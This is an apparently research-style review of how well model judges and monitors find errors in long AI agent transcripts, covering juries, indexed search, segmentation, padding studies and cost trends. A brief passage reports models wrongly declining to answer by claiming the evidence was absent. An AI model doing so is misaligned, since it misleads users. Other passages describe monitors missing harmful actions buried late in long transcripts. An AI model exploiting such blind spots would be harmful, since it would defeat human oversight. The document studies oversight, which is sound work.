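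*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) used both models and people to find errors in 2,790 runs by research agents. Two models from different families first proposed many possible errors in each run. Seven experts then checked every proposal and inspected each full run, adding errors that the models had missed. The experts spent more than 300 hours each, a combined average of at least 45 minutes per run.

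### Several judges for one trace

*Reasoning Jury*, an August 2026 study by Amazon researchers, has several models read the same trace. Each juror first works alone and lists the defects it finds, giving the step, the severity and a quotation for each. In the cheaper version, called consolidation, one more model reads the trace and all the findings, then decides which to keep. In the other, called deliberation, the jurors debate under a moderator that sees the discussion but not the trace. The researchers hoped this would stop the moderator from acting as an extra juror, but they didn't test whether it did.

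The main test used 200 solutions to very hard mathematics problems, and people had labeled every step of each solution as correct or incorrect. The score is balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the catch rate and the share of correct steps that the judge passes. The table gives it on a scale of 0 to 100, along with rates per step, some calculated from the published accuracies.

| Judge | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Informedness | Balanced F1 |
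|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of gpt-oss-120b | 52–55% | 6–7% | 0.46–0.48 | 67–69 |
| Three copies, with deliberation | 79% | 14% | 0.65 | 82.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57% | 10% | 0.47 | 69.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59% | 11% | 0.48 | 71.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 10% | 0.52 | 73.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83% | 15% | 0.68 | 83.9 |

A jury of three copies of an open-weight model beat three of the four frontier models by 9 to 13 points. GPT-5.4 alone scored slightly higher than the jury, within the margin of error, and adding four other models to GPT-5.4 raised the score only to 84.4. A jury seems to help most when no available judge is good at the task on its own.

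Deliberation cost $12.35 for all 200 solutions and consolidation cost $6.50, or 16% and 8% of the $79.13 that Opus cost. Consolidation scored 80.3. The jury didn't save any reading, since the two versions used 7.6 and 3.4 times as many tokens as Opus. It was cheaper because Opus cost about 40 times as much per output token. A jury of three copies of Opus would cost at least three times as much as one copy.

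Most of the gain came from pooling the jurors' separate findings. Counting a step as wrong if any of the three had flagged it scored 80.2 without any debate. If the jurors had missed errors independently, at least one would have caught about 90% of the wrong steps, but together they caught only 74%, so they often missed the same errors. Majority voting scored only 67.4, no better than a single juror, because jurors seldom flagged exactly the same steps.

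The solutions averaged about nine steps and 2,000 tokens, so this test provides little evidence about long traces. The jury did less well on the longer traces from the February 2025 study of error detection in reasoning, scoring 61.5, compared with 58.4 for Opus and 61.8 for GPT-5.4. A single juror caught 40% to 44% of the faulty sections, with a false-alarm rate of about 22%. The jury caught 64%, but its false-alarm rate was 40%, so informedness, which measures how well a judge tells faulty sections from sound ones, rose only from about 0.20 to 0.23.

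Similarly, *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026) found that judges who read longer stretches of a plan rejected more but were no better at telling good from bad. A high catch rate alone is therefore poor evidence that extra reading helped.

The Amazon researchers also had a jury of four open-weight models read 1,920 mathematics traces averaging 13,000 tokens. The jury flagged at least one defect in 97% of the traces with wrong answers, but also in 33% of those with right answers. Some of the flagged traces with right answers did contain real mistakes that didn't affect the answer, but discarding every trace the jury flagged would still lose a third of the traces that reached the right answer.

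### Judges that search the transcript

*CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge an index instead of the raw record. It arranges a coding agent's steps in a tree, where a step that changes the code starts a new branch and steps that only inspect things stay on the current one. The judge reads short descriptions of the steps and opens individual steps in full. It may label only steps it has opened, and it is instructed to keep looking after the first error, where people often stop.

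Judges using the index had F1 scores of 46% to 48% at naming the faulty steps, compared with 16% to 19% when they received the record directly. They also used about half the tokens, with GPT-5's average falling from 58,500 to 31,100. Adding the tree accounted for about 18 points of the improvement in F1.

Li and colleagues also report that the system's advantage over a simpler version of itself grew with the length of the run, from 1.2 points on runs of up to 15 steps to 5.1 points on runs of more than 40. These figures are hard to reconcile with the main results, where the full version beats the simpler one by about 27 points overall, because gains between 1.2 and 5.1 points cannot average 27. In the main results, the system's lead over direct reading with GPT-5 was 32 points on easy runs and 23 on hard ones, which tended to be longer. The evidence that an index helps is therefore much stronger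 than the evidence that it helps more as runs get longer.

Some records are too large for a judge to read in one request. In *MemTrace*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that store memories across many conversations and whose logs can reach tens of megabytes. The judge had to find the operation that caused a wrong answer. In one method, it followed information from operation to operation, previewing each one and opening only the stored values it needed. In another, it searched all the operations by keyword. The table gives results on 160 failures.

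| Method | Fault found by GPT-5.4 | Fault found by GPT-4.1 mini | Tokens per failure (GPT-5.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log given all at once | 19% | 13% | 1.17 million |
| Following the information | 38% | 14% | 1.88 million |
| Keyword search | 46% | 9% | 0.30 million |

GPT-5.4 found more than twice as many faults with search as it did when given the log all at once, and used about a quarter of the tokens. GPT-4.1 mini did worse with search, as did some weaker judges in the study by Lù and colleagues when they had to choose their own screenshots. The comparison slightly favors the new methods, because the judge given the log all at once did not receive many of the early operations.

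Searching shares a weakness with excerpting, because a judge misses any passage it doesn't look for, just as it would if a selector had removed the passage. Deng and colleagues found that judges often searched for words from the correct answer and jumped to the end of the log, although the fault could be much earlier.

### Faults that cross segments

A judge that reads a trace in segments can miss faults that it could find only by comparing distant passages. For example, an assistant may record a user's preference correctly, overwrite it many conversations later, and give a wrong answer long after that. A judge that sees only the last part would see no sign of the error.

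Suppose a transcript is split into 20 equal segments, and a judge can detect a fault only by seeing two passages together. If the passages are at random places, they fall in the same segment only 5% of the time. The judge could read every pair of segments together, but for a 500,000-token transcript the 190 pairs would total 9.5 million tokens. With independent errors and a false-alarm rate of 2% per pair, the judge would also wrongly flag 98% of sound transcripts.

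Repeating the user's instructions at the start of every segment takes much less compute. If they are 1,000 tokens long, this adds 20,000 tokens in all. The judge can then detect an action that broke the original instructions, but not a conflict between two later events. A running memory can carry those events forward, as long as the model that writes it identifies them as important when it first reads them.

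*When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) weighs these losses against the gain from shorter inputs. It separates the harm from breaking links between pieces, the confusion that length causes in the model, and mistakes in merging the results. Splitting works when confusion grows faster than in proportion to length and the links between pieces are manageable. To see why, suppose the loss from confusion is proportional to Lᵖ for an input of length L. Splitting the input into m equal pieces makes the total proportional to

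m(L/m)ᵖ = Lᵖ · m¹⁻ᵖ.

If p is 2, splitting the text into 20 pieces cuts this loss by 95%. If p is 1, splitting doesn't reduce the loss, and the broken links and merging mistakes make the result worse.

An operator who doesn't know which kinds of fault to expect can run one pass over the whole transcript to find distant connections and another over the segments to find local mistakes. For 500,000 tokens this costs about $8 instead of $4. If either pass can flag the transcript, though, their false alarms add up, so the second look at flagged transcripts becomes more important.

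## Is length the cause, or what comes with length?

Splitting a trace helps only if length itself makes the judge perform worse. Judges do worse on long agent runs, but long runs also tend to come from harder tasks, contain more errors and spread the relevant evidence further apart. Any of these could lower a judge's performance even if length did no harm.

### What else grows with a trace

The 50 failed runs that Qi and colleagues examined contained 381 errors in 1,373 steps, so more than a quarter of the steps were faulty. Longer runs had more errors. Each run had one critical error. The agents later repaired 62% of the other errors, while 31% persisted to the end and 7% remained but had no effect.

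With so many errors, the critical one is hard to pick out. A judge that recognized every error but chose among them at random would name the critical one about 13% of the time. If it could also rule out the repaired errors, it would have about 3.5 candidates per run and be right 28% of the time. Either way, it would do about half as well in runs with twice as many errors of each kind, even if it read each step just as carefully. This could explain part of the drop from customer-service to coding runs in TrajErrBench.

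The coding runs also differ from the shorter customer-service runs in where the evidence of an error is. Among the critical errors that annotators could classify, 73% in the coding runs contradicted the task instruction, compared with 52% in the customer-service runs. The instruction comes at the start, so a judge may have to check an action at step 80 against text from the beginning of the run.

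Accuracy doesn't always fall as runs get longer. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) grouped failed runs by token count and had a small model, Qwen-7B, look for the cause of each failure. It found no steady relationship between length and accuracy in automatically generated runs, though finding the exact step was especially hard in very long runs built by hand. On the longest quarter of runs in *AgentProcessBench* (2026), judges' accuracy fell more at finding the first error than at assessing individual steps, as one would expect if much of the difficulty came from having more steps to choose from.

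### Longer answers are more often wrong

Comparing traces that answer the same question holds task difficulty constant. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for ten reasoning models on 300 competition mathematics problems and 198 difficult science questions. Each model answered each question 16 times. For most models, the shorter traces for a given question were more often correct, and in mathematics this relationship was clearest on the harder problems.

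The share of steps in branches the model had abandoned predicted wrong answers better than length did. A higher share went with more wrong answers for all ten models, in both subjects. Feng and colleagues also took DeepSeek R1's reasoning from failed attempts, cut it off after the last abandoned branch and let the model continue. It reached the right answer 10% of the time, compared with 24% when they deleted that branch first. Some of this gain may come from using only traces that had ended in a wrong answer, since deleting more of such a trace brings the model closer to a fresh attempt.

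Length is therefore evidence about whether an answer is right, and this can distort a judge's score in either direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 100 short traces and 40 of 100 long ones are faulty. A judge that catches 60% of faulty traces and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, at both lengths, would give the right verdict on 91.5% of the short traces and 81% of the long ones. Its accuracy would fall with length even though it was equally good at catching faults and avoiding false alarms at both lengths.

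An evaluator that flagged every long trace without reading it would catch 80% of the faults with a false-alarm rate of 40%, for an informedness of 0.40. A judge that sees the whole trace could get some of its score this way, but one that sees only a short excerpt could not, unless someone told it how long the original was.

### The same translations in larger units

One way to avoid these confounds is to give a judge the same text in units of different sizes. Domhan and Zhu (2025), in *Same evaluation, more tokens*, asked GPT-4o and two Claude 3.5 models to mark the errors in machine translations. The judges received the text in segments averaging 103 tokens, in whole documents averaging 507, or in random groups of five documents averaging 2,713. The errors were the same each time, but the judges marked fewer of them in the larger units. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku also became worse at ranking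 the translation systems.

The judges' replies did not grow enough to cover everything they should have reported. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's replies averaged about 300 tokens when it judged a whole document at once, but totaled about 1,000 tokens when it judged the same document segment by segment.

Two remedies largely worked. One was to show the judge the whole document but ask it to assess one sentence at a time. This kept the number of marked errors fairly stable, especially for GPT-4o, and brought the markings on long inputs closer to those of human annotators. The other was to fine-tune GPT-4o on 43,307 examples covering all three lengths. Adding five examples of a similar length to the prompt barely helped.

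The sentence-by-sentence remedy still gave the judge the whole document, so a long input alone can't explain most of the missed errors. The judges seem to have struggled to assess many sentences in a single reply. An operator with a long trace could likewise give the judge the full text and ask about one step at a time, although this method can't penalize an omitted sentence or step. The largest units were tiny compared with an agent run, so input length could matter more at 50,000 tokens.

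### Adding text around a fixed question

Padding experiments keep the question and the relevant evidence fixed and add other text. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models this way. The researchers hid a one-sentence answer to a question among essays or scientific papers, at eight input lengths. Performance fell as the input grew, and it fell faster when the answer was less similar to the question, even though the models could answer those questions when the input was short. Chroma develops retrieval technology, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long inputs cause problems.

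Chroma also asked models 306 questions about chat histories, giving them either the full history, which averaged 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant excerpts, which came to about 300. All the models did better with the excerpts. Claude models had the largest gap, mainly because they often declined to answer when given the full history. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, said the history did not give the dates of a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomatoes, when it gave both. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, also found that four leading models gave up or offered uncertain wrong answers long before they filled their context windows. Some of the decline may therefore come from models giving up more readily.

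These results do not show whether the models failed to find the evidence or failed to use it. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to separate the two. They put up to 30,000 tokens of essays between the facts of a problem and the question. Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy on them fell by 24%.

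Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with blank space, and later hid the padding from the model while leaving the facts and the question just as far apart. Accuracy still fell. With 30,000 hidden tokens, Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list dropped from 97% to 47%. The larger commercial models, which they tested only with blank space, mostly lost much less. GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics and 1 point on multiple-choice questions, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on the mathematics and lost 4 on the multiple-choice questions.

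Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, reproduced the drop with hidden padding on two other models but disputes the explanation. Hiding the padding leaves a long gap in the model's position numbers, and the model never encounters such a gap in training. Liu therefore compared hidden padding with visible but neutral text, such as random words. The table gives the accuracy of one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on finding a code in a text and on multiple-choice questions. Without padding, the model answered 59.1% of the multiple-choice questions correctly.

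| Padding | Finding a code, 32,000 tokens | Multiple choice, 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Visible neutral text | 96–99% | 57.5% |
| Hidden text | 48–54% | 53.9% |
| Blank space | Not tested | 36.0% |

Hidden text and blank space are evidently poor substitutes for ordinary text that a reader can ignore. But finding a code requires no reasoning, and Liu did not test visible neutral text on multiple-choice questions beyond 4,096 tokens. So the decline that Du and colleagues found with essays could come from the essays' length or their content.

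### Dilution and distraction

Irrelevant text could do harm by its sheer quantity, which researchers call dilution, or because some of it resembles the evidence. The formula for attention weights inside a language model shows the difference. If the evidence has score s* and the other tokens have scores sⱼ, the evidence receives a share

a* = exp(s*) / (exp(s*) + Σ exp(sⱼ)).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that every irrelevant token scores 10 points below the evidence. The evidence gets 96% of the weight among 1,000 such tokens, 42% among 30,000 and 18% among 100,000. If they score 15 points below it, the evidence still gets 97% among 100,000. But a single other token with the same score as the evidence takes half the weight, even in a very short text. Whether dilution matters at a given length therefore depends on how far the evidence outscores the other tokens.

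Liu measured this share in more than 126,000 trials on five small models, with inputs of up to 2,048 tokens. The share accounted for 35% to 58% of the variation in how much the models' confidence in the right answer fell, while length accounted for 2% to 8%. These results are correlational, since Liu did not change the attention weights to test their effect.

Most of the drop in accuracy came from statements that gave a different code for the same item. The models found the right code 97% to 100% of the time when the text had no such statement, and 25% to 52% of the time when it had at least one. These results exaggerate the effect of distraction, because when a text gives two codes for the same item in identical wording, the question is ambiguous and even an ideal reader can only guess.

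A model that split its confidence evenly between the right code and n rivals would lose ln(n + 1) nats, or 0.69 with one rival and 1.10 with two. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 1.37 with one rival and 2.24 with two, so ambiguity alone could account for about half its loss. Adding up to five statements in the same format about other items made almost no difference, though Liu tested this only in short texts.

Chroma's distractors were fairer, because a careful reader could rule them out. For a question about the best writing advice from a college classmate, one distractor contained a college professor's best writing advice and another contained the classmate's worst. One distractor lowered performance, four lowered it further, and the harm was greater in longer inputs. Distraction and length may therefore each increase the harm the other does.

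Even unrelated text can distract a model. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) put between 1 and 300 irrelevant tokens in front of a question. Almost all of the drop in the model's support for the right answer occurred within about the first 50 tokens. Dilution would have kept increasing the harm as the text grew, so the content of the irrelevant text seems to matter more than its length, at least over such short distances.

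### Position and distance

Evidence might be easier to miss in some parts of a long text than in others. Chroma placed its hidden sentence at 11 different positions and found no notable difference. But position did matter in a separate test, where models had to copy a long series of identical words with one odd word among them. They placed the odd word most accurately when it came near the beginning.

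Du and colleagues also moved the facts of each problem from the start of the input to just before the question, with the blank space in front of both. Accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral, so the distance between facts and question cannot fully explain the drop. But blank space did unusual harm in Liu's test, so this result is weaker evidence about ordinary text.

Distance may matter more when a model has to connect two passages. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models had to recognize whether each code had appeared earlier in a long session. They made more errors as the session went on because some earlier appearances were further back and because they more often mistook new codes for repeats. When the distance stayed the same, they did not get worse. For a judge, the number of steps between an instruction and its violation could therefore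 matter more than where the violation falls in the trace.

### The number of facts to combine

Some verdicts depend on many passages. To check whether an agent stayed within a budget over 60 purchases, a judge has to find all 60 and add them up. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on tasks such as counting the positive reviews in a list. They used only items that all the models had judged correctly one at a time. The models usually succeeded on short lists, but none succeeded more than 40% of the time with 1,000 items or more.

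Chen and colleagues then more than doubled the average length of each item by adding sentences such as "The grass is green", without changing the number of items. Success rates hardly changed, wherever they put the padding. In another comparison with the number of items held fixed, prompt length had no significant relationship with success. This is good evidence that the number of items caused most of the drop in success. However, they ran the padding test only on open-weight and cheaper commercial models to save money, and they labelled the padding as irrelevant, which made it easy to ignore.

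Small error rates add up over a long list, as they do over many segments. If a model gets each item right 99.9% of the time and its mistakes don't cancel out, it will get a list of 1,000 items entirely right only 37% of the time. But occasional slips can't explain all the errors. When the models had to give a verdict on each item, Grok 4 Fast got an average of 117 items wrong in lists where it made any such mistakes.

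Copying also gives a model many chances to go wrong. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) found that all the models tested became less accurate as the text to copy grew longer. In tasks like these, the work increases with the length, so the decline does not show that length alone is harmful.

### What padding leaves out

The extra material in a real trace often relates to the question, unlike most padding. It includes abandoned plans, old versions of files and mistakes that the agent later repaired. These resemble the evidence a judge is looking for, so tests that use neutral padding probably understate their effect. Some of the extra material also helps the judge, for example by showing that a mistake had no consequences.

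Real traces are also more coherent than most padding. Chroma found that models did better when it shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text than when it left them in order. Experiments that pad with random or repeated text could therefore make long inputs look easier than they are. *BabelJudge*, for instance, lengthens agent runs by repeating steps. This suits a test of whether judges prefer longer runs, but repeated steps are not much like a long investigation.

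The type of padding can also change the result. In a test with 100 answer options, *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) found that length was not a problem for every model, but some did much worse when the padding was in English.

The question in a padding experiment also usually names the missing fact, which makes the relevant sentence easy to find. A judge of agent runs seldom gets such a clue. It may be asked only whether anything went wrong, and irrelevant text may then reduce its accuracy more. Padding also breaks the link between length and correctness. A judge that has reasonably learned to treat long answers as less likely to be correct may wrongly flag a sound trace that has been padded.

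Single readings may miss effects that build up over time. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) had models edit documents repeatedly, with or without irrelevant documents in view. The benefit of removing the irrelevant documents grew as the work went on, reaching 2% to 8% by the end. This may be more relevant to judges that search a trace over many turns than to those that read it once.

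### A test for traces above 50,000 tokens

A better experiment would start with real agent runs that are known to be sound and make a faulty copy of each, as Mohammadi did for a simulated support desk. The faults need to look natural. The method in *CORRECT* (2025) has a model take a real error, find a similar point in a correct run and rewrite the message there in the agent's own style. The later steps would also have to fit the fault, or a judge could catch the inconsistency instead of the fault itself.

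The judge would then assess both copies in each of these versions:

| Version | Tokens | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original run | 50,000 | Baseline |
| Same run with neutral material, such as unrelated directory listings | 200,000 | Length and dilution |
| Same run with repaired mistakes and old file versions | 200,000 | Distraction |
| Different runs that were long to begin with | 200,000 | Whatever padding leaves out |

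Within each version, the experimenters would vary the distance between the fault and the instruction it breaks, and the number of passages the judge needs to recognize the fault. The naturally long runs should contain the same kinds of fault at similar distances, but they will come from different tasks, so that comparison will be less well controlled than the others. The judge should also give a probability that each run is faulty, so that the experimenters can tell whether the judge has become more cautious or less able to separate sound runs from faulty ones.

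Suppose the catch rate falls from 80% to 70% while the false-alarm rate stays at 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this drop in informedness, the experiment would need about 430 pairs of sound and faulty runs per version, or somewhat fewer if the same runs appear in both versions. A judge would read about 560 million tokens, which would cost roughly $4,500 at $8 per million. Confirming that the original runs are sound would cost much more, because one person reading them all in full at 238 words a minute would need about 5,600 hours. The experiment would therefore be practical only with tasks where a program can check most of what the agent did.

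## Will better models and cheaper tokens remove the problem?

Most of the experiments on length used models from 2024 to early 2026. Models have since improved and prices have fallen, so some of the difficulties may already be out of date.

One side expects attention to become cheap. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, writes in *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* that any capability that exists today will soon cost very little if current trends continue. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did well on a test with inputs of up to a million tokens, the programmer Simon Willison suggested that OpenAI might have overcome one of the lasting problems with long inputs. If both are right, an operator will soon be able to have an excellent judge read any trace several times for a few cents.

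Others expect traces to grow at least as fast as prices fall. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that harder problems take more reasoning and that users pay for this reasoning every time, whereas a developer pays for training once. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog post about Ord's disagreement with Epoch AI, describes his conclusion as a lasting economic burden. Ord is concerned with the cost of producing long reasoning, but each trace also takes time or money to check, and cheaper tokens don't make people read faster.

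### Falling prices

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The rate varies a lot between benchmarks. In the 18 months after January 2025, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold, from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about 3-fold a year, for one set of competition mathematics problems, to 1,000-fold at some levels of performance.

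These estimates measure the cost of answering questions, which also falls when a model writes less. Most of the cost of judging a long trace comes from reading it, so a judge that writes less saves little. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, reading a 50,000-token trace costs 40 cents and writing a 1,000-token verdict costs 4 cents. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra costs an average of $4.00 per task on a broad index of benchmarks, 36% less than the $6.24 of GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. But the input price fell by only 20%, from $10 to $8 per million tokens. Some of the other savings probably came from shorter outputs, since OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports 22% fewer output tokens on one internal benchmark.

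Operators can save more by switching to a smaller model once it catches up with a larger one. GPT-6.2 Sol scores about the same on that index as GPT-6 Astra did, and its input costs $2 per million tokens. The cost of reading 50,000 tokens with a model of that general ability therefore fell from 50 cents to 10 cents in two months, although Sol may be worse at judging long traces.

Rereading has also become much cheaper because providers charge less for text that a model has already processed in a recent request. This cached text costs $0.40 per million tokens with GPT-6.2 Astra and, according to Anthropic, $0.20 with Claude Fable 5.2. In the earlier example, the judge that reread everything after each of 100 steps cost about $20 at full price. If only the newest step is charged at full price and the rest is cached, the judge costs about $1.40 with Astra, plus any charge for storing the text.

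### How fast runs are lengthening

There seems to be no good record of how the number of tokens in a typical agent run has changed from year to year. The available evidence covers task length, measured by how long the tasks take people. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a late 2025 estimate by the evaluation group METR. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks of 4 hours and 49 minutes, but an 80% chance only for tasks of up to 27 minutes. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, found that the length of tasks AI can do was doubling about every three months, or increasing about 16-fold a year, with similar results under several limits on cost.

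The number of tokens may grow more slowly than this. Redwood Research warns that AI systems may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of any given length, and these may also leave shorter records. Newer models also tend to use fewer tokens for the same work. Shorter reasoning doesn't always help the evaluator, though. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor partly because the model can solve problems in fewer written steps.

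However, a single run can now involve many agents. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes a run in which Claude Fable 5.2 built a prototype operating system by coordinating more than 1,000 subagents for eight days. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each of 1,000 subagents left a transcript of 50,000 tokens, having a model read them all once would cost $400 at $8 per million tokens. A person would need about 2,600 hours, more than a working year.

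### The cost of judging one run

Suppose that runs get g times longer each year and that the price of reading a token at a given quality falls by a factor of p. If one pass costs C₀ today, then after t years it will cost

C₀ · (g/p)ᵗ.

The cost falls as long as g is smaller than p. The next table starts with a run that has 50,000 tokens today and uses Epoch AI's estimate that prices fall 13-fold, with invented growth rates for the run's length. The 16-fold row assumes that tokens grow as fast as Redwood Research's task lengths. The rereading column uses 500-token steps and GPT-6.2 Astra's cache price, and assumes that this price also falls 13-fold. The last column assumes a reading speed of 238 words a minute.

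| | Tokens | One pass by a model | Rereading after every step, with caching | One person reading in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 50,000 | $0.40 | $1.39 | 2.6 hours |
| In a year, same length | 50,000 | $0.03 | $0.11 | 2.6 hours |
| In a year, 2 times longer | 100,000 | $0.06 | $0.37 | 5.3 hours |
| In a year, 4 times longer | 200,000 | $0.12 | $1.35 | 10.5 hours |
| In a year, 16 times longer | 800,000 | $0.49 | $20 | 42 hours |

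Reading a run once gets cheaper unless runs grow more than 13-fold in the year. The cost of rereading the run after every step rises roughly with the square of its length, so that gets cheaper only if runs grow less than about fourfold.

The 13-fold rate may be too optimistic, since Epoch AI measured it on benchmarks rather than on judging traces. If prices fell only 3.2-fold, the slowest of the earlier estimates, one pass over a run four times longer would cost 50 cents, slightly more than today. The prices for GPT-6.2 Astra apply only to requests below 272,000 input tokens, so the actual cost in the last row could be higher than the table shows.

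Human reading time grows in proportion to trace length in every scenario. At the annotators' wages in the *TRAIL* study, a full human reading already costs more than a hundred times as much as a model's pass. If model prices fall 13-fold and wages don't change, it will cost more than 1,300 times as much, whatever the length of the run. Operators will therefore have a strong reason to leave nearly all the reading to models. But people will still have to read some of the traces that the models passed, and those traces will be getting longer.

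A larger volume of text could also offset the savings from cheaper reading. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity of AI hardware to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If agents wrote 4.6 times as much text and reading became 13 times cheaper, the cost of a model reading all of it once would fall by about two thirds, but people would need 4.6 times as many hours to read the same share of it.

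### Finding a passage in a million tokens

The laboratories' main evidence that models handle long inputs better comes from a test called MRCR. The model reads a long conversation containing several nearly identical requests, such as requests for a poem on the same subject, and has to reproduce the reply to a particular one. The matching requests are called "needles", so with eight needles the model has to pick the right reply from eight similar ones.

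Google's version of the test allows a comparison with 2025. The table gives eight-needle results from two Google DeepMind model cards, *Gemini 3.1 Pro* and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026).

| Model | Date | 128,000 tokens (average) | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 77.0% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 84.9% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 77.3% | 26.6% |
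| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | 91.8% | 54.0% |

By August, Gemini 3.7 Flash had reached 97.0% at 128,000 tokens, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*.

Scores are even higher on OpenAI's version of the test, though the two versions are not directly comparable. In December 2025, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reported that GPT-5.2 scored nearly 100% with four needles in inputs of up to 256,000 tokens. With eight needles, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens and 73.8% between 512,000 and one million. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 100% and 96.3% in the same two ranges.

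Anthropic's benchmark table for Claude Fable 5.2 has no long-context test. A reader's list of figures from Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives earlier models' scores on one such test, GraphWalks. In GraphWalks, a model must follow links through a large network written out as text. With million-token inputs, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 68.1% and Mythos 5 scored 79.4%.

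These are large gains in less than a year. Judging a trace also involves finding a passage among similar ones, as when a judge has to tell the current version of a file from seven old ones. The gains could matter most for faults that show up only when a judge combines several passages. Suppose the score is the chance of finding each passage, and these chances are independent. Near the top of the length range, GPT-5.6 Sol would then find all five passages needed to spot such a fault 22% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 83% of the time.

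### From finding to judging

Like most padding experiments, MRCR specifies exactly what the model should find, but a judge of agent runs seldom has that information. MRCR also doesn't test whether the model can spot mistakes in the conversation. Every conversation contains the requested reply, so there is no equivalent of a trace without errors, and MRCR can't measure how often a model raises false alarms. A model could therefore score 100% and still be a poor judge. GraphWalks is somewhat closer to judging because the model has to connect many distant pieces of text, but its rules are exact, while a judge often has to decide whether an agent's choice was reasonable.

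Anthropic also says that Claude Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens in long tasks. An agent doing such a task can take notes and test its results, so the same may not be true of a judge that has to give a verdict on someone else's finished transcript.

Longer context windows do not remove the need to divide the reading either. GPT-6 Astra can fill its context window when working in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The usual remedy was to summarize the work so far, but OpenAI notes that each summary can leave out details such as why a fix failed. Astra can instead keep notes and search the earlier context windows. A judge of such a run would face the same limit, so it would have to search the record or read it in pieces.

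Most of the direct evidence on judging very long transcripts concerns models from early 2026, which missed harmful actions far more often when those actions came after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from the same period, scored only 26.3% on Google's test at a million tokens. Newer models may well have improved at both, but a higher score on Google's test doesn't show how much better they have become at catching harmful actions in long transcripts.

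### Models differ, and short tests do not predict long ones

A model's score at one context length doesn't reliably predict its score at another. Between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average score at 128,000 tokens rose by eight points, while the score at a million tokens stayed the same. General ability doesn't reliably predict long-context performance either. In Google's comparison of July 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 beat Gemini 3.6 Flash on a test of knowledge work and two coding tests, but scored 71.6% on the long-context test, 20 points below Gemini. Google chose the tests and has an interest in the result, but a gap that large is hard to dismiss.

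Models vary in a similar way when they judge. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) found that two of seven monitors that were near-perfect on short sessions were barely better than chance on long ones, and that nothing in their short-session results predicted this.

This makes it harder to take advantage of falling prices. Much of the saving comes from replacing an expensive model with a cheaper one that has caught up on general benchmarks, but an operator who switches judges no longer knows the catch rate on long traces and would have to measure it again at the lengths the new judge will read. The operator could test several models on the same set of traces with known faults, but as runs get longer the set would need longer traces, and people would have to check at least some of them.

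Model judges are getting cheaper per token and probably per run. The time people need to review runs is not falling, and it will increase if they try to read the same share of longer runs. No one seems to have published catch rates and false-alarm rates for the models of late 2026 on real agent runs of several lengths, so we don't know how much accuracy they lose as runs get longer.

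## Dividing a fixed reading budget among many traces

A model can read every trace in a large evaluation for a few hundred dollars, but the people who check its verdicts have limited time. Someone therefore has to decide which traces they open and how far into each one they read.

### Where the next minute should go

The general rule is to spend the next minute wherever it most reduces the expected loss. Let pᵢ be the chance that trace i is faulty, Lᵢ the loss that finding the fault would prevent, and dᵢ(t) the chance that t minutes of reading would reveal it. Those minutes are worth

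pᵢ · Lᵢ · dᵢ(t),

and the next minute should go to the trace where this product is rising fastest.

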